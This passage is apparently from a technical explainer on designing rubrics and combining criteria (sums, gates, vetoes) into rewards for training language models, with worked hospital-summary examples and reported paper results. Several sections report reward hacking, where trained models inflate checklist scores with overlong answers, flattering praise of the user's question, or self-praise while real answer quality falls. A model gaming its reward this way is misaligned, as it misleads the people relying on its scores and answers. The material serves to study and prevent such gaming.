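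Without such instructions, judges can be too lenient. Goel and colleagues found that models small enough to run on their own machines often passed too many items when they graded plans directly against the rubric. Making the judge list a plan's weaknesses first made it stricter and brought its verdicts closer to those of Claude Sonnet 4. But Claude was one of the judges that rejected most of what the experts accepted, so agreeing with it more closely does not mean being more accurate.

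The strict verdicts were still useful for comparing models. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and all three judges scored that model higher than the original on the full test set. But the verdicts would not have worked for a pass mark based on the experts' standard. The experts found that the original model's plans met 74% of the requirements, while the judges' scores for that model on the full test set ranged from 18% to 36%.

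### Duplicates, quotas and missing answer keys

Fit criteria are easy to add, so a long checklist can accumulate items that do little or do harm. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* gives two tests for duplicates. The additional-signal test checks whether two criteria give different information about the answer. The remove-one test checks whether deleting a criterion would change what the rubric evaluates or only how it distributes points. A rubric with "Clear writing", "Clarity of prose" and "Writing is easy to understand" fails both tests and penalizes an unclear answer three times.

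A criterion is not redundant merely because another depends on it. Code must compile before it can pass its tests, but the two checks measure different things. "Mentions serious bleeding" and "Gives the bleeding rates on drug and placebo" are harder to classify. Any summary that meets the second criterion also meets the first, so the guide would call the first redundant. But deleting it would remove credit from summaries that mention the bleeding without figures. An ordered criterion would keep that credit.

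Under the guide's test, a quota fails if an answer could easily get full marks and still be poor. For example, a rubric for a recommendation fails if it gives 5 points for "At least 10 pros" and 5 for "At least 10 cons" without checking whether the pros and cons are relevant or repeat each other. According to the guide, a rubric can give one point for each of five study tips if the tips do not overlap and each has a concrete example of how to apply it.

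A criterion can also be clear but leave the judge with nothing to check against. "Totals are correct" is a simple requirement for a set of 30 invoices, but a judge that isn't given the correct totals has to calculate them or guess. The guide calls this ungrounded verification.

Asking a language model to find such faults did not work very well. The guide describes a test in which known faults were inserted into 60 rubrics written by experts and Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to name the fault in each. It was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound and never identified a missing source or answer key. A statistical classifier named the fault correctly 75% of the time, but it had the advantage of using the difference between each damaged rubric and the original.

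Even good criteria can have the wrong weights. In 10 of 48 expert rubrics, the criteria with more weight tended to be those that a panel of five simulated experts considered less essential. Because the experts were simulated, this is only evidence of a mismatch with a language model's opinion. The guide also reports that an answer could fail one criterion the panel considered essential and still keep 95% of its score, averaged over the worst case for each rubric.

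### Choosing between the two kinds of criteria

The usual advice is to use fit criteria to decide whether an answer is acceptable and discriminating criteria to decide which answer is best. Some of the claims behind this advice are better supported than others.

Fit criteria are easier to verify only if the rubric defines how much is enough and the judge has the information to check it. Many presence checks and hard constraints are easier to verify, but this is much less true of broad absence checks and requirements without an answer key. Judges can also disagree with experts about what counts as meeting a requirement, as the research plans show.

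A more convincing claim for fit criteria is that they are easier to explain. If a manager rejects a summary because it omits the bleeding rate, the writer knows what to fix. The writer has much less to work with if the reason is that the summary is "less insightful than the other summaries".

Fit criteria can no longer distinguish between summaries once every summary meets them. That may be a success for the hospital, since every summary is now acceptable. It is a problem only for someone who wants to know which summary is best, because a list of requirements describes what an answer must have and may omit what makes it excellent. For example, two summaries could meet every requirement and present the same figures, but only one might show the board that the drug makes sense only for patients with a low risk of bleeding.

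Discriminating criteria can separate those two summaries, but someone first has to decide that the conclusion makes the first one better. Someone also has to revisit the choice of criteria as the systems change.

| Purpose | Fit criteria | Discriminating criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Well suited, if the list covers what the user needs | Poorly suited: the best summary in a weak set may still omit the bleeding |
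| Ranking | Useful until nearly all answers meet them | Well suited to strong answers, but only for the systems and the idea of quality behind them |
| Reward in training | Discourage the model from dropping a requirement, but give no signal when every answer in a group passes | Keep giving a signal among good answers, but need replacing as the model improves |

A hard enough checklist can both check requirements and separate strong systems. HealthBench Hard consists of requirements, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 33.1 on it, far below the maximum. Checks that something is absent from a response can separate strong systems too. *EvidenceAgentBench* describes two benchmarks from the company micro1, one on pathology reports and one on clinical-trial documents. In both, penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference in scores between the leading models.

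Fit criteria can rank strong answers, but making a checklist hard enough to do so makes it depend on a comparison set again. HealthBench Professional includes examples that were difficult for recent OpenAI models at about 3.5 times their rate in the original pool, according to the abstract quoted on the benchmark site Wizwand. Later models will probably need a new selection. Low scores don't guarantee that a benchmark separates models, either. The three models that LLM Reference tracks on HealthBench Hard scored between 32.0 and 33.1. At least two of them belong to the GPT-5.6 family, so the three may be about equally good, but their distance from 100 doesn't show which is best.

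A very hard checklist also makes a poor pass/fail test. On HealthBench Professional, physicians answered the same tasks in their own specialties, with web access and no time limit, and still scored below the best AI system, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians. If passing required full marks, many replies from qualified specialists would probably fail. Someone would have to choose a lower threshold, which the requirements don't specify.

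One rubric can both check requirements and distinguish strong answers from adequate ones if it marks which criteria are essential. ResearchRubrics gives its criteria weights from −5 to 5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, and an answer that doesn't meet them is fundamentally flawed. The optional ones describe what makes an adequate answer strong. Xie and colleagues similarly separate standard reasoning steps, known errors and bonus insights. But a reader who sees only the total score can't see these distinctions. Sharma and colleagues point out that a report that scores 60% could have dangerous gaps, or could be sound and only lack polish.

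## Sums, gates and vetoes: combining criteria into one score

A total such as 60% is ambiguous because a weighted sum makes points interchangeable. An answer can miss an important criterion and make up the points by meeting easier ones, which is called compensation. Compensation does more damage in training than in evaluation, because training makes answers that gain points this way more common.

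Suppose the manager scores summaries on six equally weighted criteria, three about the benefit and three about the harm. Three summaries each meet four of the six.

| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the main result | no | yes | yes |
| Gives its uncertainty | yes | yes | no |
| Describes the patients studied | yes | yes | yes |
| Names the main harm | no | yes | yes |
| Gives its rate | yes | no | no |
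| Says who is most at risk | yes | no | yes |

All three score 4/6, or 0.67, but A is nearly useless to the board. It gives a margin of error for a difference it never states, and it reports that 3% of patients had "serious events" without saying that these were bleeds. B and C both report that the drug keeps patients out of hospital and can cause serious bleeding. If these three answers formed a GRPO group, every advantage would be zero, so the model would not learn to avoid A.

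Heavier weights help in this case. If the main result and the main harm count three times as much as the other criteria, A scores 4/10 and the other two score 8/10. But on a rubric with 20 minor criteria, an answer that meets all 20 and misses both important ones would still score 20/26, or 0.77.

### Gates and vetoes on the same three summaries

A gate gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. The manager could put one gate on the benefit criteria and another on the harm criteria, each worth half the score. A veto is a gate on the whole score. Here it would set the score to zero if a summary omits the main result or the main harm, and otherwise leave the sum unchanged.

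| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One gate per group | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Veto on main result and main harm | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The gates remove all of A's credit, as the manager wanted. They also remove all of C's, because C has one omission in each group. B is about as useful as C but keeps its credit for the benefit, because both of its omissions concern the harm. In GRPO, B would get an advantage of +1.4 and the other two −0.7 each, so training would discourage C as strongly as A.

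The veto gives the most sensible scores here if the manager has picked the right essentials. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* to train models that answer questions about images. An answer scores zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and otherwise gets the weighted sum. Their models averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than models trained with ordinary checks of the final answer. The two rewards differed in several ways, though, so the gate may have contributed little.

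The judge could also read all six criteria and give one overall mark. It might put C above B because the board can act on knowing who is at risk, but the manager would have no rule for predicting or correcting that choice. Even Gunjal and colleagues, whose models did best with overall marks, note that weighted sums offer more control, though the weights are hard to tune.

### What one more criterion is worth

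Let pᵢ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion i, and assume that these probabilities are independent. With a weighted sum, the expected score is Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ, so raising pᵢ raises the score at a constant rate of wᵢ / Σ wᵢ, or 1/6 in the example, whatever else the answer contains.

With a gate, a group of three criteria contributes W × p₁p₂p₃ to the expected score, where W is the group's share of the total weight. The derivative with respect to p₁ is W × p₂p₃. For a group of any size, it is

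∂E[R] / ∂pᵢ = W × Π pⱼ, over the other criteria j in the group

as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives. In the example W is 1/2. If the model meets each of the other two criteria 90% of the time, the rate is 0.5 × 0.81, or 0.41, more than twice the rate under the sum. If it meets each of them only 30% of the time, the rate is 0.045, about a quarter of the rate under the sum. The two rules give the same rate when each of the other criteria has a probability of about 58%.

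A gate thus rewards completing a nearly finished group but barely rewards adding an isolated fact. The drawback is that a weak model's first improvements hardly raise its score. Treating the facts as independent makes the gate look harsher than it usually is, because a model that finds the bleeding in the trial report will often find the rate on the same line.

### A higher score and worse medical answers

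*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the effect of compensation in training. Its main experiment trained the small model Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, with a weighted sum over long checklists as the reward. The study then gave the model two scores. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, the kind of checklist that the training rewarded. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Physicians wrote these criteria, and the training did not use them.

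Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The smaller model's answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case, one of which warns against an overly wordy referral.

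DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the reference judge for both measures, agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with one another (a macro-F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). The direction of the result is still well supported. Without seeing any rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. The size of the drop is less certain, because appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points when scored by Doubao-lite, a judge from the same family as the training judge.

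The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. They compared the weighted sum with two alternatives. One groups the same criteria without rewording them and requires all the criteria in a group to be met together. The other, the paper's own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description.

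| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With a summed score, a model could gain about six points by deleting its key recommendation and mentioning one more item. Grouping removes the gain from naming an item but barely penalizes the deletion. This may be because the untrained model's answer already fails most groups, which under the payoff formula leaves it little credit to lose.

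### Which explanations survive the controls

The study changed one part of the training at a time to find the cause of the drop. The KL penalty in the table lowers the reward as the trained model's output probabilities move away from the original model's.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with the response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
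| Sum, with critical criteria tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Sum, plus one criterion on relevance | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Heavier weights worked for the three summaries but had no effect here. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter without restoring appropriateness, so length alone is probably not the cause. But those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show what a much tighter limit would do.

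The KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. Two weaker settings left appropriateness at 25.8 and 27.9 and still reduced coverage. The penalty worked better with ProRubric, where a moderate setting gave 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage.

The experiment controls less fully for the choice of judge. GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven of the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (rank correlation 0.84), so the ranking is not a quirk of one reference judge. But every run with a rubric reward used the same training judge, Doubao-mini, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop a better training judge would have prevented.

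Fine-tuning the model without reinforcement learning, on the highest-scoring of six answers to each prompt, raised appropriateness to 66.3. The rubrics can evidently pick out good answers from a small set, and the harm occurs when a model is optimized to maximize their sum.

Regrouping the criteria tests compensation most directly, because their wording stayed the same. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. Giving one overall mark did slightly better, and so did a version of ProRubric that gives partial credit for each group, at 36.3. The paper therefore claims only that it helps to stop scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores, not that strict gates are the best rule.

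Adding a single criterion to the plain sum helped almost as much as regrouping did. The criterion asks the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the asker. The paper doesn't count it as part of its method because it is so close to what the physicians' criteria check. But the result suggests that the problem was partly compensation and partly a missing criterion.

The effect also varies by domain. The study scored 200 prompts in each of four domains on relevance, fit to the user, redundancy and handling of uncertainty. With the weighted sum, these scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, an improvement for which the paper has no firm explanation. Regrouping the original criteria helped about as much as ProRubric in dialogue but much less in science, where the criteria require whole derivations and the judge had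 trouble with long combined lists.

### Failure clauses

A gate has no effect on a fault that no criterion mentions. ProRubric therefore ends each group's description with a failure clause, which names a fault that makes the group fail regardless of what else the answer contains. For the harm criteria in the trial summary, the clause might be "Fails if it calls the drug safe or puts the bleeding after minor side effects."

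In one of the paper's examples, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. DeepSeek-V4-Pro turned a checklist of 32 criteria into four groups, covering emergency recognition, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. The emergency group fails if the answer omits urgent medical evaluation or presents the situation as non-urgent. The judge reads each group's description and returns a single verdict for it.

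In the edit experiment, failure clauses penalized the needless test, and the reward fell by 5.8 points. Their effect in training is less clear, because removing them lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a smaller difference than the variation between ProRubric's own training runs.

Points from one group can also still make up for points lost in another. In the car accident rubric, the emergency group is worth 59 of 233 points, so an answer that presents the situation as non-urgent can still score 75% if it satisfies the other three groups. A veto on the emergency group would prevent this.

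ProRubric scores 36.8 on appropriateness, 10.8 points above the weighted sum but far below the untrained model's 54.1. The paper describes this as a trade-off, since the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the checklist. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in 67% of clear decisions, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%. Imitating selected answers did much better on appropriateness and about equally well on HealthBench, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a hard science test by 12 points, whereas ProRubric raised it by 7.

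### The case for partial credit

Sums have an advantage over gates when a model is still weak. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, argue that separate criteria give a model partial credit to learn from, which a single pass or fail does not. Suppose a model meets each of three criteria 30% of the time, independently. It meets all three in only 2.7% of answers, so in a GRPO group of eight answers there is an 80% chance that none meets all three. The gate then gives no signal, while a sum would usually separate the answers. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each medical checklist into one all-or-nothing group, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the GRPO groups.

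Gates also magnify the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marks one criterion as unmet, a good summary loses 1/6 under the sum and 1/2 under a gate. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained was right on 95.0% of individual criteria, but with about three criteria per answer, it got all of them right for only 87.3% of answers. Asking for one verdict on the whole group doesn't avoid the problem, because judges tend to make more errors on compound criteria.

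The strongest evidence against strict gates comes from Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. They map which criteria depend on others. In the trial summary, the uncertainty means little without the result, and the bleeding rate means little without the harm. A strict gate removes a criterion's credit when the one it depends on fails. Their soft gate reduces the credit according to how confident the judge is:

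credit = p × (q + (1 − q)λ)

Here p is the judge's score for the dependent criterion, q is the probability that the criterion it depends on holds, and λ is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. Suppose the judge is 45% confident that a summary names the main harm and certain that it gives the rate. With λ at 0.2, the rate keeps 56% of its credit, but a strict gate with a 50% cutoff would leave it none. If the judge is certain about every criterion, summary A keeps only a fifth of the credit for the uncertainty and the rate, so it scores 2.4/6, or 0.40. The other two summaries still score 0.67.

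Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each rule and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal tests.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft gates | 72.6 | 73.9 |

In 300 human-labelled cases, soft gates preserved 65% of the credit that dependent criteria deserved, while strict gates preserved only 23%. This is consistent with strict gates discarding valid credit when the judge is unsure.

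These results partly conflict with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where grouping the criteria raised coverage on HealthBench. The reason is unclear because the studies used different models, judges and kinds of gate. Lv and colleagues also had no separate measure like the physicians' appropriateness criteria, on which gates had their largest advantage over the sum.

A simpler option is to keep the sum and write the dependency into the criterion. For example, "Gives its rate" becomes "Names serious bleeding as the main harm and gives its rate." When Lv and colleagues rewrote criteria this way, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, a gain more than half as large as that from soft gates.

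Sums also suit tasks that reward wide coverage. On ResearchQA, one such test of scholarly answers, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1 with the smaller model. ProRubric's answers tended to summarize the main approaches and sometimes left out niche cases that the test counted.

### Vetoes and diminishing returns

Vetoes appeared early in rubric training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with more than 10,000 rubrics. (Their "anchors" are whole rubrics, not descriptions of score levels.) In early runs, the model learned to raise its reward without improving. The researchers examined answers with suspiciously high rewards and found two common tricks, praising the user's question and praising the answer itself. They then wrote a filter that gave a zero to any answer with either trick.

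The paper reports that the filter stopped sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but it gives no figures for this. The trained model averaged 5.2 points more than the original on seven benchmarks, though that gain reflects the whole method, not just the filter.

The same paper describes saturation-aware aggregation, in which each further improvement on one dimension adds less to the total. A simple example is to take the square root of each score before averaging. Suppose one summary scores 1.0 on benefits and 0.4 on harms, while another scores 0.7 on both. Their plain averages are equal, but with square roots the averages are 0.82 and 0.84, so the balanced summary scores higher. Unlike a veto, this method still lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another, but less than a plain average does. It can also encourage superficial coverage, because the first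 small improvement on each dimension adds the most to the total.

Limiting what one criterion can contribute also helps when the judge gives continuous scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* scores each criterion by the judge's log-probability for "yes" minus its log-probability for "no". Equal weights don't give criteria equal influence on this scale. If meeting the page limit raises the score by 20 on average and saying who is at risk raises it by 4, the page limit has five times the influence.

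Converting the scores to yes or no creates many ties. With Mistral-7B as judge, the continuous scores ranked 75.3% of answer groups without any error, while the yes/no verdicts did so for only 31.4%, partly because ties counted as errors. Making the average gaps equal lowered the result for continuous scores to 70.3%, because it also magnified noise on criteria with small gaps. Capping how far any one criterion can separate two answers gave the best rankings. But this test defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria met, so it would treat summaries A, B and C as equally good.

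Later designs combine sums and vetoes in different ways. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, adds up partial credit but cancels it if the answer falls into a listed pitfall. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, penalizes only the dimension in which an agent breaks a strict rule. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the score by a yes/no verdict for each veto, including vetoes added during training.

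False alarms add up when a rubric has several vetoes. If each of five vetoes wrongly fires on 5% of good answers, and the errors are independent, 23% of good answers score zero. Vetoes are therefore safest when they are few and easy for the judge to check. For the trial summary, "Names serious bleeding" would be a reasonable veto, while "Explains the risks adequately" would sometimes zero a good summary over a difference in taste.

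## Why mistakes about the best answers matter most in training

A veto wrongly applied to a good summary ranks it below plainly worse ones. This error lowers a system's benchmark score by a few points, but it can do more harm in training, because training moves the model towards whatever scores highest. How the judge scores the best answers therefore determines what the model learns to produce. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this idea as a theorem and uses it to design a method for improving rubrics. The "tail" is the high end of the quality range.

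### How a reward reweights answers

With a KL penalty, GRPO training tries to maximise

average r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, r(y) is the judge's score for answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The model that maximises this expression gives each answer a probability proportional to

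π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose β is 0.1 and four trial summaries start out equally likely. After training, the one that scores 0.95 is about 2.7 times (e times) as likely as the one that scores 0.85. The ratio is the same for the two that score 0.25 and 0.15, but each of these is about 1,100 times less likely than the summary that scores 0.7 higher. The model will hardly ever write either, so it makes little difference if the judge has them in the wrong order.

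### The theorem

Theorem 1 of *Chasing the Tail* makes two assumptions. The true quality of the original model's answers is uniform between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them lie between 0.9 and 1. The judge's scores have the same distribution, so the judge can put answers in the wrong order but can't bunch them together. The function f turns an answer's true quality into its score, and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an answer that scores u. After training,

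expected quality = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

The numerator adds up true quality, with each score u weighted by e^(u/β), and the denominator is the total weight. The theorem also gives the distance from the original model:

KL = ((1/β − 1)e^(1/β) + 1) / (e^(1/β) − 1) − ln β − ln(e^(1/β) − 1)

This formula doesn't contain f, so a good judge and a bad one move the model equally far. Any difference in quality comes from the ranking alone.

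With β at 0.1 and a correct ranking, f⁻¹(u) is u, and expected quality rises from 0.5 before training to 0.900. If the judge reverses the top tenth, so that the best answer scores 0.9 and one of quality 0.9 scores 1, expected quality is 0.890, a loss of about 0.010. Reversing the bottom tenth instead lowers expected quality by only 0.0000013. The first loss is larger by a factor of e^(0.9/0.1), or e⁹, which is about 8,100. After training, 63% of the model's answers have scores in the top tenth and fewer than 0.01% have scores in the bottom tenth.

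The loss at the top grows as β falls and the model optimises harder. The table is calculated from the two formulas. In the last column, the judge ranks the top tenth correctly and reverses the order of the rest.

| β | KL | All correct | Top tenth reversed | Only top tenth correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.469 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.807 | 0.803 | 0.493 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.642 |
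| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.842 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.980 | 0.919 | 0.974 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.990 |

If the judge ranks the top tenth of answers in reverse order, quality peaks at about 0.925 when β is near 0.04 and then declines towards 0.9. This is a mild form of reward hacking. The trained model still ends up beating 90% of the original model's answers, so quality would collapse only if the judge's errors covered a wider range.

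The last column also shows that Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, that ranking the high-quality answers correctly is enough to guide training, holds only under strong optimisation. At β = 0.2, a judge that is right only about the top tenth of answers leaves the model slightly worse than it was before training. β must fall below about 0.03 before this judge does better than one that is wrong only about the top tenth.

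A developer could avoid the damage by raising β, but a penalty strong enough to do that also prevents most of the learning, as it did in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

### What a ceiling changes

The theorem is about reversals, but a rubric that is too easy produces ties. Ties break the second assumption because many answers share the top score. Breaking ties at random is the simplest way to restore it. If the judge can't tell the answers in the top tenth apart, the loss is exactly half the loss from reversing them, or 0.005 at β = 0.1. With ties alone, quality rises towards 0.95, the average of the tied answers, as β falls, and never declines.

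In GRPO, ties also remove the training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that even a perfectly accurate reward trains a model slowly if it gives that model's answers nearly the same score. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) compares ways to recover a signal from prompts where every answer gets the same high reward, and finds that adding deliberately wrong answers to the group works best. That helps a model tell right from wrong, but it wouldn't show the hospital's model which of two sound summaries is better.

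When every answer in a group deserves the top score, a single judging error can also push training in the wrong direction. If the judge wrongly fails one of sixteen equally good summaries on a single criterion, that summary gets an advantage of −3.9, however little the criterion is worth. Random errors should largely cancel out over many prompts, but if the judge makes errors more often on short answers, the model learns to write longer ones.

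### Finding what separates the two best answers

The remedy in *Chasing the Tail* is to refine the rubric where it ties. Zhang and colleagues call it refinement through differentiation, and it has four steps:

1. A language model, the proposer, writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. The judge scores a pool of candidate answers with that rubric.
3. The proposer reads the two highest-scoring answers, looks for what separates them, and revises the rubric accordingly. It may add, rewrite, split or delete criteria and change their weights.
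4. The judge scores the pool again with the new rubric, and the process repeats.

The candidate answers come from stronger models because the model in training seldom writes excellent ones. Training a conventional reward model on these stronger answers worked badly. On medical prompts, the win rate was 22.4% with a reward model trained on pairs of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 26.8% with one trained on the base model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that reward models pick up superficial features of the stronger model's style, which a written criterion can leave out.

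In one example, a girl has pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both diagnose an infected clot in a vein behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20. The proposer adds a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only the first answer meets, and another about which other nerves the clot may affect. The scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

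The proposer isn't told which answer is better, so it decides both what the difference is and which side of it deserves credit. The second answer here explains how an infected tear duct could have caused the clot, and a different proposer might have rewarded that instead. The method reliably turns a tie into a ranking, but whether the ranking is right depends on the proposer's medical judgement. Similarly, when a manager uses two good summaries to sharpen a top anchor, whether the new anchor is right depends on the manager's judgement.

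### Better rubrics, better training

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 prompts from each of three collections. GPT-4.1 was the proposer and GPT-4.1-mini was the training judge. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "diverse" pool drew on 16 leading models. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size.

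| Training | Filtered prompts | LMArena prompts | Medical prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 4.1% | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.9% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 0.300 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
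| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Refinement clearly helped, most of all on medical prompts. The evidence for diversity is weaker, because diversity added 1.0, 0.4 and 3.0 points to the win rates, and the sampling error for a difference between two rows is about 2 points with 1,000 test prompts. The first rubric was also a weak baseline, since supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, beat it on two of the three collections.

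To see whether the rubrics had become better at judging the best answers, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics ranked two answers in the same order as GPT-4.1. The pairs of strong answers came from Qwen3-8B, and the pairs of weak answers came from the untrained base model. They counted ties as errors.

| Rubric | Strong pairs | Weak pairs |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
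| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The two rows with a single pair are the most direct test of the theory. The good pair produced a slightly better rubric for weak answers, and the great pair produced a better one for strong answers. Training went better with the great pair on all three collections, as the theorem predicts, though several of the differences are small.

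The rubric may have done better than chance despite its low accuracy of 49.2%, because ties count as errors. If 20% of pairs tied, for example, the rubric was right on 61.5% of the rest. *Chasing the Tail* doesn't report the number of ties, which also makes the rise from 40.3% to 49.2% hard to interpret. A useless new criterion that split tied pairs at random would raise accuracy, because half of those pairs would come out right. Splitting 18% of all pairs this way would account for the whole rise. However, random criteria wouldn't have produced better models, so the training results suggest that at least some of the new criteria were informative.

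Refinement also delayed reward hacking. In longer runs on medical prompts, the training reward rose similarly with every rubric. With the first rubric, or one refined with a single pair, the win rate peaked and then fell rapidly after about 60 steps. With the rubric refined with the great and diverse pairs, the decline began after roughly 160 steps. The paper's ICLR 2026 version reports the same pattern in finance. A rubric fixed before training can apparently postpone the decline but not prevent it. This is one reason methods such as *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) revise the rubric during training.

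### The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the results

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also supplied the preferences behind both the win rates and the accuracy figures. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both so that disagreement between two models wouldn't obscure the effect of the candidate answers. This does isolate that effect, but a model trained on GPT-4.1's criteria may simply have learned GPT-4.1's preferences.

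The rise on HealthBench from 0.300 to 0.351 is a partial check, because the benchmark's criteria came from physicians. But the model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also gained on HealthBench's checklists while its answers got worse, so the rise can't rule out the same problem here.

Two later papers with the same lead author re-implemented the method as a baseline for their own methods. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to write the rubrics, and *Rubrics on Trial* used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both report accuracy on the same nine sets of answer pairs, with half credit for a tie.

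| | *RubricArmor*: first rubric | Refined | *Rubrics on Trial*: first rubric | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine sets | 70.1% | 74.0% | 71.1% | 76.0% |
| Reasoning | 53.7% | 68.1% | 62.1% | 84.2% |
| Difficult chat pairs | 74.7% | 72.4% | 73.3% | 72.0% |

Splitting ties at random gains nothing under this scoring, so the refined criteria must contain real information. But that information was mostly about reasoning and mathematics, where one answer is often wrong. On the difficult chat pairs, refinement did slightly worse than no refinement.

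Both papers also trained models with these rubrics. For Qwen2.5-7B in *RubricArmor*, refinement raised the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval by 7.1 points over the first rubric, but by only 1.7 points after a correction for answer length. In *Rubrics on Trial*, the corresponding gains were 10.9 and 3.9 points. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B in *RubricArmor* kept its whole gain after the correction, so longer answers don't explain all of the improvement. Still, Zhang and colleagues didn't correct their win rates for length and only told GPT-4.1 to ignore it, so part of their improvement may come from longer answers.

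### Where the theorem may not apply

The assumption about quality is fairly harmless, because one can always measure quality as the share of the original model's answers that an answer beats, which is uniformly distributed by construction. The assumption about scores is more restrictive. A rubric with three criteria can give only a handful of different scores, and when most answers do well, the scores bunch near the top.

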